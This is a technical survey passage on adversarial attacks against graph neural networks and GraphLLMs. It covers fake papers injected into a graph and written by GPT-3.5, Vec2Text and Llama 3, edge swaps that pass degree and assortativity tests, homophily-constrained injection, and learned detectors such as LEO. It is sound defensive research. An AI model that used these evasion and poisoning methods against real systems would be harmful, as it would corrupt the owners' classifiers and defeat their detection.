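In a text-attributed graph, each node comes with its full text, such as a title and abstract. Lei and colleagues studied how effective attacks remain when the attacker must write this text. They used injection attacks, in which the attacker adds new nodes with their own links and leaves the existing ones unchanged. They argue that uploading a fake paper is easier than changing a published one. On Cora, the attacker could add 60 papers with up to 20 links each, enough to increase the number of edges by 23%. The fake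 papers were added after the GCN had been trained.

Earlier injection attacks optimised the embeddings directly, without producing any text. Lei and colleagues compared these with two attacks that do produce text. The first optimises the embeddings and then converts them to text with Vec2Text, which reconstructs a text from its embedding. The second prompts GPT-3.5 to write a misleading paper, for example one that belongs to every topic at once or one on martial arts in Japanese history. The table shows the GCN's accuracy under the most damaging version of each attack. GTR, a language model that produces embeddings, encoded all texts for the GCN. For the converted texts, the figures come from attacks with an extra term that keeps the fake embeddings closer to those of real text.

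| Attack | Cora | CiteSeer | PubMed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.2% | 75.9% | 87.9% |
| Embeddings injected directly | 31.1% | 21.5% | 38.3% |
| Embeddings converted to text | 65.7% | 64.8% | 58.6% |
| Text written by GPT-3.5 from a prompt | 80.8% | 70.8% | 75.4% |

Most of the damage on Cora and CiteSeer disappeared once the attacker had to supply text. The optimised embeddings did not correspond to anything a person could write. On Cora, the average cosine similarity between the embedding the attacker wanted and the embedding of the converted text was only 0.14, where 1 is a perfect match. One fake paper produced without the extra term mentions the liner notes of an album called "The Lion's Pie". Adding the term raised the average similarity to 0.67, but the text was still gibberish. GPT-3.5 wrote fluent abstracts, but they did much less harm.

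A third method worked far better, though only against a model that uses word lists. It selects the most damaging words from the 500-word vocabulary and has a language model write an abstract containing them. If the abstract contains the chosen words and no others from the vocabulary, it reproduces the intended features exactly. On Cora, accuracy fell from 86.5% to an average of 46.5% when Lei and colleagues injected the word lists directly, and to 47.7% when GPT-3.5 turned them into abstracts.

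The first of the method's two weaknesses is that longer word lists are hard to fit into an abstract. GPT-3.5 used 84% of the requested words when the list had about 30, as in a typical Cora paper, but only 53% when it had 100. More capable models might use more of them.

The attacker also has to guess how the defender will represent the text. When one of the injection strategies used fake abstracts written by Llama 3, a GCN that used word lists classified 48.3% of the test papers correctly. With the same abstracts, a GCN that used GTR embeddings classified 78.2% correctly, down from 87.2% before the attack.

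A defender can also give the texts to a language model and ask it for the topic. When Lei and colleagues did this without labelled examples, the attack lowered accuracy from 78.6% to 74.8% on Cora and from 89.8% to 89.3% on PubMed. On Cora, however, the language model was about eight points less accurate than the GCN before any attack. On PubMed, it reached 89.8% even without using neighbouring papers, and fake neighbours have no effect in that setup.

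These results suggest that attacks on embeddings overstate what an attacker who has to write real text could achieve. Such an attacker could still do harm, because a defender who still uses word lists would lose almost as much accuracy as if the attacker had not had to write any text.

### Measuring whether a text is plausible

Lei and colleagues measured readability by perplexity, which is lower when a language model is better at predicting each next token, or word piece, in a text. A perplexity of 100 means the model did about as well as if it were choosing evenly among 100 options each time. They used GPT-2, an older language model, and cut every text to its first 32 tokens. Original Cora abstracts averaged 110, while the texts converted from embeddings averaged 624, or 547 with the extra term, so perplexity does identify gibberish.

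Low perplexity is harder to interpret. The papers that GPT-3.5 wrote from prompts had average perplexities between 14 and 21, far below those of the genuine abstracts. They were fluent but unusually predictable, so a defender who knew the normal range could flag them. The measure also covers only the first 32 tokens, so it misses later errors that a reader would spot at once. For example, well after that point, one abstract by Llama 3 claims an improvement of "up to [X]%", with the placeholder left unfilled.

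Newer research focuses on GraphLLMs, which combine a graph with a large language model, and often measures how far a text has moved from the original. *TrustGLM* (2025) defines a text attack as a search for the version closest in meaning to the original that still changes the prediction. *Unveiling the Vulnerability of Graph-LLMs* (2025) compares attacks at matched thresholds of cosine similarity, so that none gains an advantage just by changing the text more. One of these attacks, SemAttack, can replace words with synonyms, alternatives that suit the context, or typos. A typo keeps the meaning but is one of the easiest edits for a reader to notice, so high similarity is much weaker evidence that a change is hidden than that the meaning is preserved.

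Some recent papers still rely on graph statistics. *Can LLMs Fool Graph Learning?* (2026) presents BadGraph, an attack in which a language model helps choose changes to both text and edges. The paper reports that homophily hardly changed as the budget rose from 500 to 1,500 edges, and uses this as evidence that the attack preserves the graph's overall properties. Homophily does not measure whether the altered texts read naturally.

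Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *S-GAP*, judge the text and the link together, whereas Nettack's rule and perplexity both examine a text in isolation. They ask a language model to rate the plausibility of each link as low, medium or high, given the papers it joins. This is closer to how a suspicious reader would judge whether one paper would really cite the other. On Cora, earlier attacks produced a much larger share of low-plausibility links than the original graph contains. Li and colleagues attribute this to writing the text and choosing the links in separate steps, so that the text gives no reason for the link.

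Their own attack plans the text and links together. A language model selects which part of the target's subject to keep and what foreign subject to introduce. The system then writes the text, chooses the links, measures how far a surrogate GNN's confidence falls, and uses the result to revise the plan. Its ratings were much closer to the original graph's, and its success rate was on average 7.02% higher than that of the strongest earlier attacks across four datasets and three GraphLLMs.

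The rating comes from a language model, though, so it may differ from a human reader's judgment of plausibility. The attack can also get a good rating by changing the target itself. The version that edits existing papers links the target to papers with very dissimilar texts and rewrites the target's abstract to make those links believable. Li and colleagues design the plan to preserve the target's topic, but a rating of the links cannot confirm that the rewritten abstract is still on that topic.

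## Do tests on graph statistics restrain an attacker?

Nettack's degree test compares one statistic of the whole graph before and after an attack. Other researchers have since proposed similar tests on other statistics. Zügner and Günnemann argue that attackers should always be required to pass the degree test, but several later studies conclude that such tests hardly restrain an attacker.

### Other statistics of the whole graph

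Hussain and colleagues (2021), who developed an attack called Structack, compared degrees with the two-sample Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) test, which doesn't assume a power law. Let $F(x)$ be the share of nodes with at most $x$ links in the original graph, and $F'(x)$ the same share in the changed graph. The test statistic is the largest gap between them:

$$D = \max_x |F(x) - F'(x)|$$

If 40% of papers had at most two links before the attack and 37% afterwards, and no other gap is larger, $D$ is 0.03.

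The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic $D$ is the largest gap, over all $x$, between the shares of papers with at most $x$ links before and after the attack. For two independent lists of $n$ numbers each, the usual 5% threshold for $D$ is about $1.36\sqrt{2/n}$. For Cora's 2,708 papers that is 0.037, or about 100 papers. When a paper goes from three links to four, only the gap at $x = 3$ changes, and only by one paper. An attacker who adds links can therefore move nearly 100 papers past each degree level before $D$ reaches the threshold. Doing this at ten levels takes about 1,000 link ends, or 500 new links, which is more than 9% of the links in Cora. An attack that adds five links to a single paper changes no gap by more than six papers, so this test cannot detect it.

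Hussain and colleagues applied the same test to clustering coefficients, which measure how many of a node's neighbours link to each other. For node $i$ with degree $d_i$,

$$c_i = \frac{\text{number of links among the neighbours of } i}{d_i(d_i-1)/2}$$

If a paper has three neighbours and two of them are linked to each other, one of the three possible pairs is linked and the paper's clustering coefficient is 1/3. A false link to an unrelated paper adds a fourth neighbour and three unlinked pairs, so the coefficient falls to 1/6. But if none of the paper's neighbours were linked to each other, the coefficient is zero before and after the false link is added.

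Chen and colleagues (2022) applied the KS test to node homophily, the cosine similarity between a node's features and a weighted sum of its neighbours' features. This measure is closer to what a GNN uses because it includes the node features. According to Gosch and colleagues, Chen and colleagues found that adding and removing edges barely changed the distribution of these scores, whereas injecting fake nodes clearly changed it. The test is therefore more useful against injected nodes than against the edge changes discussed here.

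Jintang Li and colleagues (2021) proposed measuring the change in degree assortativity, which is the correlation between the degrees at the two ends of an edge. It is positive if well-connected nodes tend to link to each other and negative if they tend to link to poorly connected ones. Let $M_{ab}$ be the share of edges that run from a node of degree $a$ to a node of degree $b$, counting every edge once in each direction. Let $\alpha_a$ be the share of edge ends at nodes of degree $a$, and $\sigma^2$ the variance of the degree across all edge ends. Then

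$$r = \frac{\sum_{a,b} ab\,(M_{ab} - \alpha_a\alpha_b)}{\sigma^2}$$

(Gosch and colleagues print $\alpha_a^2$ in place of $\alpha_a\alpha_b$, which must be a slip, since $r$ would then not be zero in a graph where degrees mix at random.)

Li and colleagues used the change in $r$ to describe attacks but did not limit it. Gosch and colleagues point out that a limit would be hard to choose. All the attacks in that study were very effective, yet they changed assortativity by at most a few percentage points, and by less than 1% on most of the graphs, including Cora and Pubmed.

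### Swapping edges until the graph reverses

The main theoretical objection is that an attacker can change what the graph implies about each node's class without changing these statistics. The edge swap described earlier passes any test on degrees. In the notation of Gosch and colleagues, the attacker replaces an edge $(i,j)$ between two neural-network papers and an edge $(u,v)$ between two theory papers with $(i,v)$ and $(u,j)$. Every node keeps its degree, so Nettack's $\Lambda$ and the KS statistic $D$ for degrees both remain zero however often the attacker repeats the swap. Each swap nevertheless replaces two links within topics with two links between topics.

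A test on assortativity doesn't prevent this either. The attacker only has to choose edges so that $i$ has the same degree as $u$, and $j$ the same degree as $v$. The new edges join the same pairs of degrees as the old ones, so every $M_{ab}$ stays the same and $r$ doesn't change. Gosch and colleagues expect many suitable pairs in real graphs, because most nodes have few edges and most edges join nodes of the same class.

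A graph of eight papers can show the whole process. N1 to N4 are about neural networks and T1 to T4 are about theory. At the start, the papers on each topic form a chain, so the two at the ends have one link each and the two in the middle have two each.

| | First chain | Second chain | Links within a topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | N1–N2–N3–N4 | T1–T2–T3–T4 | 6 of 6 |
| After swap 1 | N1–T2–T3–T4 | T1–N2–N3–N4 | 4 of 6 |
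| After swap 2 | N1–T2–T3–N4 | T1–N2–N3–T4 | 2 of 6 |
| After swap 3 | N1–T2–N3–T4 | T1–N2–T3–N4 | 0 of 6 |

Swap 1 replaces N1–N2 and T1–T2 with N1–T2 and T1–N2. Swap 2 does the same at the other end of the chains, and swap 3 exchanges the two middle links. The assortativity is −0.5 in every row because each swap exchanges endpoints of equal degree. If swap 1 had instead joined N1 to T1 and N2 to T2, all degrees would still be the same, but the assortativity would have risen to 0.25.

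In this example the final graph is again two chains of four, so it has exactly the same shape as the original if we ignore the topics and words. Every statistic of the structure alone, including the clustering coefficients, is therefore unchanged. Many real graphs, however, contain triangles, which swaps tend to break. A test on clustering coefficients might eventually detect the changes in such a graph, unless the attacker picks edges that aren't part of any triangle.

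Reversing a whole graph also takes far more edits than an ordinary budget allows. The average paper in Cora has 3.16 links within its class and 0.74 to other classes, according to figures from Gosch and colleagues, so about 81% of links stay within a class. Lowering that share to 50% would take about 820 swaps, or nearly 3,300 edits in a graph with 5,278 edges.

A few swaps can still do a lot of damage to the papers they touch. With a budget of 5% of Cora's edges, the attacker can make 65 swaps. If each swap replaces the only link of two papers with a link to the wrong topic, up to 130 papers end up with no neighbour from their own topic, while the degrees and the assortativity stay the same. Gosch and colleagues also prove, for a random graph model in which nodes of the same class are more likely to link, that no edits change a node's most probable class faster than removing links to its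 own class and adding links to the other. Each of these swaps removes a same-class link from all four nodes involved and gives each a link to a different class.

The argument depends on links carrying information about the class. If a paper's words alone determine its topic, rewiring its citations doesn't change the correct label.

Harmless edits can also change assortativity. Swapping two edges between neural-network papers can change $r$ if the edges join nodes of different degrees, even though every link still joins two papers on the same topic. A limit on assortativity could therefore forbid this swap while allowing all three swaps in the table.

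### Attacks that have to pass the degree test

The swap shows that an attacker can evade these tests in principle, but not how much having to pass them weakens a real attack. Zügner and Günnemann measured this for their own attack, usually called Metattack. Metattack treats the graph as a setting of the training procedure and estimates how each edge change would affect the model's loss after training. It makes the permitted change with the largest estimated effect, then repeats until it has used up its budget.

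They ran the attack on Citeseer with and without the degree constraint and plotted a GCN's accuracy against the number of changes. In both cases no node could lose its last link. They concluded that the constraint did not significantly limit the damage. This comparison covers only one model and one graph, but their main experiments all applied the constraint, so they also show how much harm an attack can do within it. The table gives the share of unlabelled nodes that a GCN misclassified after training on a graph altered by the strongest version of the attack.

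| Edges changed | Cora-ML | Citeseer | Political blogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.6% | 28.5% | 6.4% |
| 1% | 17.0% | 29.2% | 11.4% |
| 5% | 24.5% | 34.6% | 22.5% |
| 10% | 34.5% | 38.6% | 26.1% |

At 5% on Cora-ML, Metattack makes 399 changes, whereas Nettack's threshold allows only about four insertions between papers with three links each unless other changes offset them. About 81% of Metattack's changes on Cora-ML were insertions, so it did not match each one with a deletion and must have kept the exponent steady partly by where it placed the new links. One way to do this, as described earlier, is to attach some of them to papers with a single link. Zügner and Günnemann report that the attack has a slight tendency to connect papers with few links. It needed no special strategy for this, because it skipped any change that would have failed the test and took the next best one.

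Gosch and colleagues examined another possible benefit of the degree test, which is that it might keep out edits that change a node's true class. They generated graphs from a model with power-law degrees, for which the most probable class of each node is known, and ran Nettack with and without the test. They measured over-robustness, which occurs when a classifier keeps its old prediction although the true class has changed. Over-robustness should have fallen if the test had filtered out class-changing edits, but the test hardly changed it for budgets from one edge up to the target's degree plus two. In one setting, where the features carried almost no information, the test increased over-robustness for a GCN.

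### Attackers who aim to score low

Metattack treats the degree test as a fixed limit. Jo and colleagues studied what happens when an attacker tries to keep a statistic low. They examined Nettack's likelihood-ratio test and three KS tests on degrees, clustering coefficients and node homophily.

Jo and colleagues attacked Cora using projected gradient descent (PGD), which temporarily treats each possible edge change as a number between 0 and 1. The attack adjusts these numbers to increase the model's error, then uses them as probabilities to select actual changes. They first ran it without regard to detection, at budgets from 4% to 20% of the graph's edges. To evade detection, they then used PGD to generate four times as many candidate changes as the budget allowed and picked from these one at a time, always taking the change that kept the chosen statistic lowest. With a budget of 4%, for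 example, the candidates amount to 16% of the edges.

This simple selection cut the scores by 64% to 100%, and by at least 97% for three of the four measures. The attack's effect on the model's accuracy shrank by at most 2 percentage points, and it grew slightly for the clustering and likelihood-ratio tests.

The likely explanation is that many candidate edges do similar damage. A false edge harms a prediction mainly by bringing in a neighbour with the wrong features, while its effect on the degree distribution depends on how many links its two ends already have. The attacker can therefore choose among harmful edges by degree without doing much less damage. The cases where the attack improved also show that PGD had not found the most damaging edges. The loss of 2 points is therefore relative to one imperfect attack, and the best possible attack might lose more or less.

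In a second experiment, Jo and colleagues made changes one by one from a pool equal in size to 20% of Cora's edges, again keeping the statistic as low as possible. The scores stayed close to zero until the attacker had changed 5% to 12% of the edges, depending on the measure. None of the four measures reached statistical significance at p = 0.05 before 10% of the edges had changed, which in Cora means more than 500 edges. For the KS test on degrees, this agrees well with the calculation above, in which an attacker could add about 500 links before any gap reached 100 papers.

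This second result doesn't apply directly to Nettack. Jo and colleagues used the conventional significance level, while Nettack's threshold is about a thousand times lower, so a score close to zero on their scale could still fail Nettack's test. A lower threshold would make the test more sensitive to careless attackers, but it would not help much against an attacker who can easily remove nearly all of the score. Jo and colleagues concluded that fixed rules about global statistics imply an unrealistically naive defender, and proposed a measure that learns to recognise suspicious edges.

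### Dropping the test or keeping it

Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues (2022), in *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, attacked seven well-known defences and limited the attacker only by the number of edges changed. They gave three reasons for leaving out the degree constraint:

1. The degree distribution is only one, arbitrarily chosen, way to tell two graphs apart.
2. It describes the whole graph, and its relationship to the class of any individual node is unclear.
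3. The experiment by Zügner and Günnemann had shown that it makes almost no difference to how well an attack works.

The first reason is the weakest, because researchers could answer it by testing several properties at once. The second is much harder to answer, because the edge swap changes every link from the right topic to the wrong one while keeping degrees and assortativity exactly the same. The third is based on a single plot for Citeseer, but Nettack's results and the experiments by Jo and colleagues also support it.

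Mujkanovic and colleagues consider the constraint similar to an extra, weak defence. On this view, a defender may screen incoming graphs by their degrees, and researchers should then study how well the screening works against an attacker who knows about it. The screening should not be part of the definition of an adversarial example, because that would suggest that any graph that passes is a fair test of the model.

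Zügner and Günnemann drew the opposite conclusion from the same plot. They argue that researchers should always enforce the constraint, because the attack remains effective, the changes become less noticeable, and the check adds very little computation. The test does exclude some crude attacks, which are not convincing examples of hidden ones because a simple count of links would expose them. If an attacker added new links equal to 5% of Cora-ML's edges, all between papers with three links each, the graph would fail even at the conventional threshold, which allows 148 such insertions.

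This is a good reason to run the test when a study claims that its attack would go undetected, but a weaker reason to require it in every study of robustness. If the constraint hardly changes the damage, it hardly changes the measured vulnerability either. Differences between software versions of the test also make results harder to compare. The reply by Zügner and Günnemann does not address the second objection, because passing a test that ignores classes is not evidence that the classes have stayed the same.

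Both sides also rely on tests that all measure the distance between the altered graph and the clean one, a comparison many defenders couldn't make. The attacker has the clean graph and can use the tests to check their work, but in a poisoning attack the defender may receive only the altered version. For example, a company that collects a network of web pages has no earlier copy without the false links.

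A defender who has a clean copy of the graph doesn't need summary statistics, since a list of the edges that differ would reveal all three swaps in the example of the eight papers. The statistics are more relevant to a defender who has an older copy of a graph that has since grown. That defender would have to know how much the degrees, clustering and assortativity normally shift as the graph grows, which can't be learned from the thresholds used in these tests.

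## Judging a change by whether a defender can detect it

A company with no clean copy of its network cannot compare statistics before and after an attack, but it can still look for edges or nodes that seem out of place. Under the detection-based account, which assumes this kind of defender, a change is unnoticeable if a competent detector cannot tell the altered edges or nodes from the genuine ones.

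Judging a change by whether a defender can detect it is probably the closest match to what "unnoticeable" meant for images, where the standard is whether a person can see the change, not how many pixels it alters. For a graph, a detection program can take the person's place. This standard also fits the practical reason for studying attacks. A defender who can identify the false links can delete them before the model uses them, so the attack does little harm, even if it would have badly damaged an undefended model. If the defender cannot find the links, the attack is a real threat, even if it would have failed a degree test that the defender does not run. The standard also becomes stricter as detectors improve, whereas a threshold on the degree distribution stays fixed.

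Jo and colleagues argue for a version of this view. Attackers use noticeability measures to check their own work, so a useful measure should resemble what a realistic defender would do. Keeping the score low should require an attacker to do less damage, and the score should rise even when only a few edges have changed. As described earlier, the fixed tests on degrees, clustering and homophily met neither requirement on Cora.

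### How well a node matches its neighbours

The simplest detectors rely on homophily. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding and Improving Graph Injection Attack by Promoting Unnoticeability*, measure it for each node $u$ with the score behind the KS test on homophily, which they call node-centric homophily:

$$h_u = \cos\left(X_u,\; \sum_{j \in \mathcal{N}(u)} \frac{X_j}{\sqrt{d_j}\sqrt{d_u}}\right)$$

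Here $X_u$ is the feature row of node $u$, $\mathcal{N}(u)$ is the set of its neighbours and $d_u$ is its degree. The sum is close to the one a GCN computes, but it leaves out the node's own row. The cosine is 1 if the two rows point in the same direction, 0 if they are orthogonal and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

Suppose the vocabulary has four words, "network", "training", "proof" and "bound". The target paper contains the first two, so its row is (1, 1, 0, 0). It has two neighbours, with rows (1, 1, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 1, 0). If every neighbour has two links, they all get the same weight, and the sum points in the direction (2, 1, 1, 0). The target's homophily is then $3/\sqrt{12}$, or 0.87. If an attacker adds a link to a theory paper with the row (0, 0, 1, 1), the target's homophily drops to 0.67.

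An attacker who adds an edge between existing papers cannot change the other paper's words. In an injection attack, the attacker can also choose the new node's features. Chen and colleagues rescale the features, so they can also be negative. If the attacker links the target to an injected node with the feature row (−1, −1, 1, 1), the target's homophily drops to 0.29. The injected node is even more unusual, with a homophily of −0.71 if both its links go to papers with the target's words.

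Chen and colleagues show that this holds beyond the example. For a GCN without the ReLU step, they prove that injecting nodes can do at least as much damage as changing edges with the same budget. For edge additions, they replace each false edge with an injected node that is linked to both ends of the edge and whose features have the same effect on the target's scores. The attacker can then adjust these features to do more damage, but no step of this adjustment makes the injected node more similar to the target, so the extra damage comes with lower homophily.

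Their plots are consistent with this. The shift from injected nodes appears as a clear tail of low values. Neither the original graph nor one with altered edges has this tail.

### When the defender prunes dissimilar links

A defender can exploit that tail by ignoring links between nodes with very different features. Chen and colleagues call models that do this homophily defenders. One existing example is GNNGuard, which prunes such links. Ordinary injection attacks did little or no damage against GNNGuard, while edge changes still altered some predictions.

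They then gave the attacker a reason to keep homophily high. The attacker now minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{atk}} - \lambda\,\frac{1}{|V_{\text{atk}}|}\sum_{u \in V_{\text{atk}}} h_u$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{atk}}$ is the usual attack loss, which is lower when the attack does more damage, and $V_{\text{atk}}$ is the set of injected nodes. A larger $\lambda$ puts more weight on blending in. This is a soft constraint, unlike Nettack's fixed threshold. Chen and colleagues argue that a hard limit would simply cut all the injected links, because an attack that ignores homophily produces nothing that would pass.

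The table gives results for Cora with three ways of choosing links. PGD places them at random, TDGIA uses a rule to find vulnerable nodes, and ATDGIA is Chen and colleagues' variant of TDGIA that accounts for homophily. Each figure is the accuracy of the best model in its group, which a defender could reach by choosing the right model. The strongest defences add layer normalisation, adversarial training or both to other models.

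| Attack on Cora | Homophily defenders, attack unconstrained | Homophily defenders, attack constrained | Strongest defences, attack unconstrained | Strongest defences, attack constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.7% | – | 87.3% | – |
| PGD | 83.1% | 52.6% | 85.7% | 78.0% |
| TDGIA | 83.4% | 57.0% | 85.7% | 79.5% |
| ATDGIA | 83.1% | 42.2% | 85.4% | 76.9% |

An ordinary neural network that ignores the links scored 61.8%, so a defender facing any of the three constrained attacks would have done better to ignore the links than to rely on pruning. The strongest defences lost much less.

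The constraint has the opposite effect on a GCN with no defence. As $\lambda$ rises, the attack does less damage because the attacker gives up the most harmful features. The constraint still lowered accuracy by a further 1.6 to 6.3 points, depending on the attack, when averaged over all the models that Chen and colleagues tested on Cora.

Chen and colleagues claim that the constraint makes evaluations more reliable. Without it, attackers take a shortcut that a simple filter can block, which makes the filter look like a robust model. The table supports this claim, because homophily defenders would appear to lose only two or three points on Cora if they were tested only on the unconstrained attacks, when they can lose more than 40. Comparisons between defences are fairer if none is rated robust for stopping only easily detected attacks.

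But this mainly supports designing attacks with the defence in mind, which Mujkanovic and colleagues recommend for other reasons. An attack that gets past one filter may still be caught by other detectors.

Chen and colleagues also prefer evasion attacks because a defender who trained on a clean graph knows what normal links look like and can detect changes by comparing new data with them. If the training graph is already poisoned, the defender lacks that reference and may not notice anything wrong during training. When Chen and colleagues replaced all the labels in Cora with random ones, a GCN still reached nearly 100% accuracy on its training nodes.

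### Why homophily says less about edge changes

Gosch and colleagues accept that node-centric homophily is highly relevant to injected nodes, but consider it of limited use for edge changes. Removing the tail of the homophily distribution does not constrain an attack that never produces such a tail.

They also explain how an attacker could change a node's true class while roughly preserving its homophily. In a contextual stochastic block model (CSBM), a random graph model with Gaussian node features, the features of the classes overlap. In a large enough graph, some nodes of the other class will therefore have features typical of the target's class. The attacker links the target to these nodes. Most nodes have few links, so adding a handful can change the target's most probable class.

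In the four-word example, suppose the attacker links the target to a theory paper about training neural networks, with the row (1, 1, 0, 0). The target's homophily rises from 0.87 to 0.94, although the new neighbour is from another topic. A homophily filter would rate this link as more natural than one of the genuine ones. Gosch and colleagues offer the argument informally, without proof. It also depends on the other papers' topics being known, since the false link misleads only someone who knows that the new neighbour is a theory paper.

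Newer attacks often include a homophily check. *Query-Based and Unnoticeable Graph Injection Attack from Neighborhood Perspective* (2025) presents an attack that keeps the homophily distribution close to the original. On one version of Citeseer, the attack moved a few nodes from a similarity of about 0.9 to about 0.7. *Devil's Hand* (2025), which studies poisoning of graph learning systems that protect users' privacy, also reports no significant shift in homophily and attributes this to the small scale of its changes.

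Homophily remains useful against attackers who ignore it. *Universal Graph Backdoor Defense* (2026) uses it to find backdoors, patterns that an attacker plants in the training graph so that the model later assigns nodes carrying them to a class the attacker chose. On OGB-arxiv, a large citation graph, nodes in the planted pattern had about 80% lower homophily than clean nodes under one attack and 90% lower under another. Under a third attack, which hides the pattern in the features of existing nodes, the poisoned nodes had about 89.5% lower homophily.

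### Learning what a genuine edge looks like

Jo and colleagues designed HideNSeek to measure noticeability without depending on one fixed rule. A learned edge scorer called LEO rates how likely each edge is to be genuine, and a separate calculation turns these ratings into a score for the whole attack.

LEO combines three modules:

- An ordinary GNN, which uses the links and the features of the attacked graph.
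- A GNN that first infers a new graph of likely relationships and then works on that graph, so that it relies less on links the attacker may have added.
- A direct measure of how similar the two nodes are, such as the cosine similarity of their features.

For every pair of nodes, each module produces a score and a weight. The weights depend on the two nodes and add up to one, and the final score is the weighted sum of the modules' scores. LEO can therefore give more weight to word similarity for one pair of papers and to the links for another.

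The scorer has to be trained without labels showing which edges are false. Jo and colleagues train it on the attacked graph, treating every existing edge as a positive example and an equal number of randomly chosen unlinked pairs as negative examples. The scorer learns what linked pairs usually look like, and false edges should get low scores because they don't fit that pattern.

However, the positive examples include the attacker's edges, and a flexible model could learn to accept them. Jo and colleagues therefore keep only a set percentage of the positive examples in each round of training, choosing those with the highest current scores. This also excludes some genuine edges.

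They don't filter the negative examples. An attacker may have deleted some genuine edges, which would then count as unlinked pairs, but these are too few to matter. If an attacker added 528 edges to Cora, 10% of the original number, one positive example in 11 would be false. If the attacker deleted 528 instead, only about one unlinked pair in 7,000 would be a former edge.

### From edge scores to a noticeability score

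To measure how noticeable an attack is, Jo and colleagues rank the edges by score and compute the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). For each cut-off, the curve plots the share of genuine edges that score above it against the share of false edges that do. As in their test on altered words, the area is the probability of ranking a random pair correctly, which here means placing a genuine edge above a false one.

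Suppose a graph has four genuine edges and two false ones, with these scores:

| Rank | Score | Edge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | Genuine |
| 2 | 0.8 | Genuine |
| 3 | 0.7 | False |
| 4 | 0.6 | Genuine |
| 5 | 0.4 | Genuine |
| 6 | 0.2 | False |

The four genuine edges and two false edges form eight pairs, each with one genuine edge and one false edge. The false edge at rank 3 has two genuine edges above it, and the one at rank 6 has four. The genuine edge therefore ranks higher in six of the eight pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75.

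If the graph had 400 genuine edges instead of four, with a hundred at each of the same scores, the AUROC would still be 0.75. The measure therefore still works when an attack is small. Accuracy would not work, because a detector that labeled every edge genuine would be right about 400 of the 402 edges without detecting either adversarial edge.

(An appendix by Jo and colleagues prints different definitions of the two shares, dividing both by the number of edges ranked so far. Elsewhere they describe the standard calculation, with genuine edges labelled 1 and false edges labelled 0.)

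Only someone who knows which edges are false can compute the AUROC. HideNSeek is therefore a tool for attackers and researchers, while a defender would use LEO's scores directly.

### How well the scorer finds false edges

Jo and colleagues tested LEO on six graphs. Cora, Cora-ML and Citeseer are citation graphs, LastFMAsia is a social network, and Chameleon and Squirrel consist of linked Wikipedia pages. They used five attacks, with changes equal to 10% of the edges:

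- random insertion
- DICE, which links nodes of different classes and removes links within classes
- PGD, here an attack on edges and not on the features of injected nodes
- Structack
- Metattack

LEO was compared with eleven other scorers, including simple similarity measures, regressions on a single property such as degree, and six methods based on GCNs. Two of the 30 combinations failed to run. LEO had the best average AUROC in 23 of the other 28, counting one tie.

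The table gives some of the results, including three of the five cases that LEO lost.

| Graph and attack | LEO | Cosine similarity | Degree regression | Homophily regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora, Metattack | 0.894 | 0.840 | 0.549 | 0.682 |
| Cora, Structack | 0.941 | 0.842 | 0.880 | 0.730 |
| LastFMAsia, Structack | 0.939 | 0.854 | 0.928 | 0.787 |
| LastFMAsia, PGD | 0.853 | 0.842 | 0.252 | 0.896 |
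| Chameleon, PGD | 0.880 | 0.586 | 0.943 | 0.829 |
| Squirrel, Metattack | 0.970 | 0.454 | 0.969 | 0.622 |

Comparing the words of two linked papers achieves most of LEO's detection performance on Cora under Metattack. It is almost useless on Chameleon and worse than guessing on Squirrel, where linked pages mostly belong to different classes. LEO's main advantage is that it works reasonably well across datasets without the defender having to know in advance which signal to use.

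Three of LEO's five losses were in detecting PGD attacks. On Chameleon and LastFMAsia, a regression on one property beat LEO by about 0.04 to 0.06, and on Squirrel, a regression on clustering coefficients reached 0.955 against LEO's 0.926. The other two losses, also on Squirrel, were small. For Metattack, a method based on matrix factorisation beat LEO by only 0.002.

LEO is also useful as a defence. When Jo and colleagues deleted the lowest-scoring edges and trained three kinds of GNN on the remaining graph, accuracy improved for all three. The gain over the best rival filter was up to 12.4%.

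### What false edges have in common

LEO succeeds partly by detecting patterns that were already known. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graphs* (2020) found that attackers add more edges than they delete, and that most of the added edges join nodes with different labels and very different features.

In *Quantifying the Noise of Structural Perturbations on Graph Adversarial Attacks*, Fang, Yang and colleagues (2025) explain, under simplified assumptions, why an attacker may prefer to link a target to a poorly connected node. They estimate the harm from a false edge by multiplying the weight a GCN would give the new neighbour by how different the two nodes are. For a target with two links, a new neighbour that had one link before the attack gets a weight of 0.29, while one that had 20 gets 0.11. The attacker would therefore prefer the first unless the second were at least 2.7 times as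 different from the target.

The evidence on whether attacks favor low-degree nodes is mixed. *GUARD* (2022) found that almost half of the nodes that three single-target attacks most often connected to their targets had fewer than two links. But Wu, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Robustness of Graph Neural Networks against Adversarial Attacks*, report a higher average degree for altered edges than for clean ones, 5.5 against 3.4 under Metattack. These results don't strictly contradict each other, because *GUARD* counted only the nodes chosen most often, while Wu and colleagues counted all the altered edges. Still, a detector that always treated low degree as suspicious would do badly on some attacks. This may be why the degree regression's AUROC on LastFMAsia fell from 0.928 under Structack to 0.252 under PGD.

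Wu and colleagues found a larger difference in edge betweenness, which measures how many of the shortest paths between nodes run through an edge. Under Metattack, it averaged 0.0037 for altered edges and 0.0013 for clean ones. They conclude that such measures can help detect attacks. But in the same comparison, randomly altered edges averaged 0.0036, against 0.0017 for clean ones. Links between distant parts of a graph typically have high betweenness, whether or not an attacker added them.

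The same seems to be true of LEO. On Cora, its AUROC was 0.894 for both Metattack and randomly inserted edges. It apparently detects edges that are unusual for the graph, and an attacker's edges tend to be unusual.

Defenders may also be able to detect an attack from how the false edges are arranged. *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Classification via Bayesian Optimisation* (2021), which studies models that classify whole graphs, found that false edges tend to cluster and often share an endpoint. A detector that judges edges one at a time makes little use of this pattern.

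### Unusual links that are genuine

A paper that applies neural networks to medieval farming may cite work on both subjects. A citation to a farming paper would have low feature similarity and high betweenness, so a detector would probably flag it. Deleting the citation would remove correct information, and perhaps the only link that shows what the paper is about.

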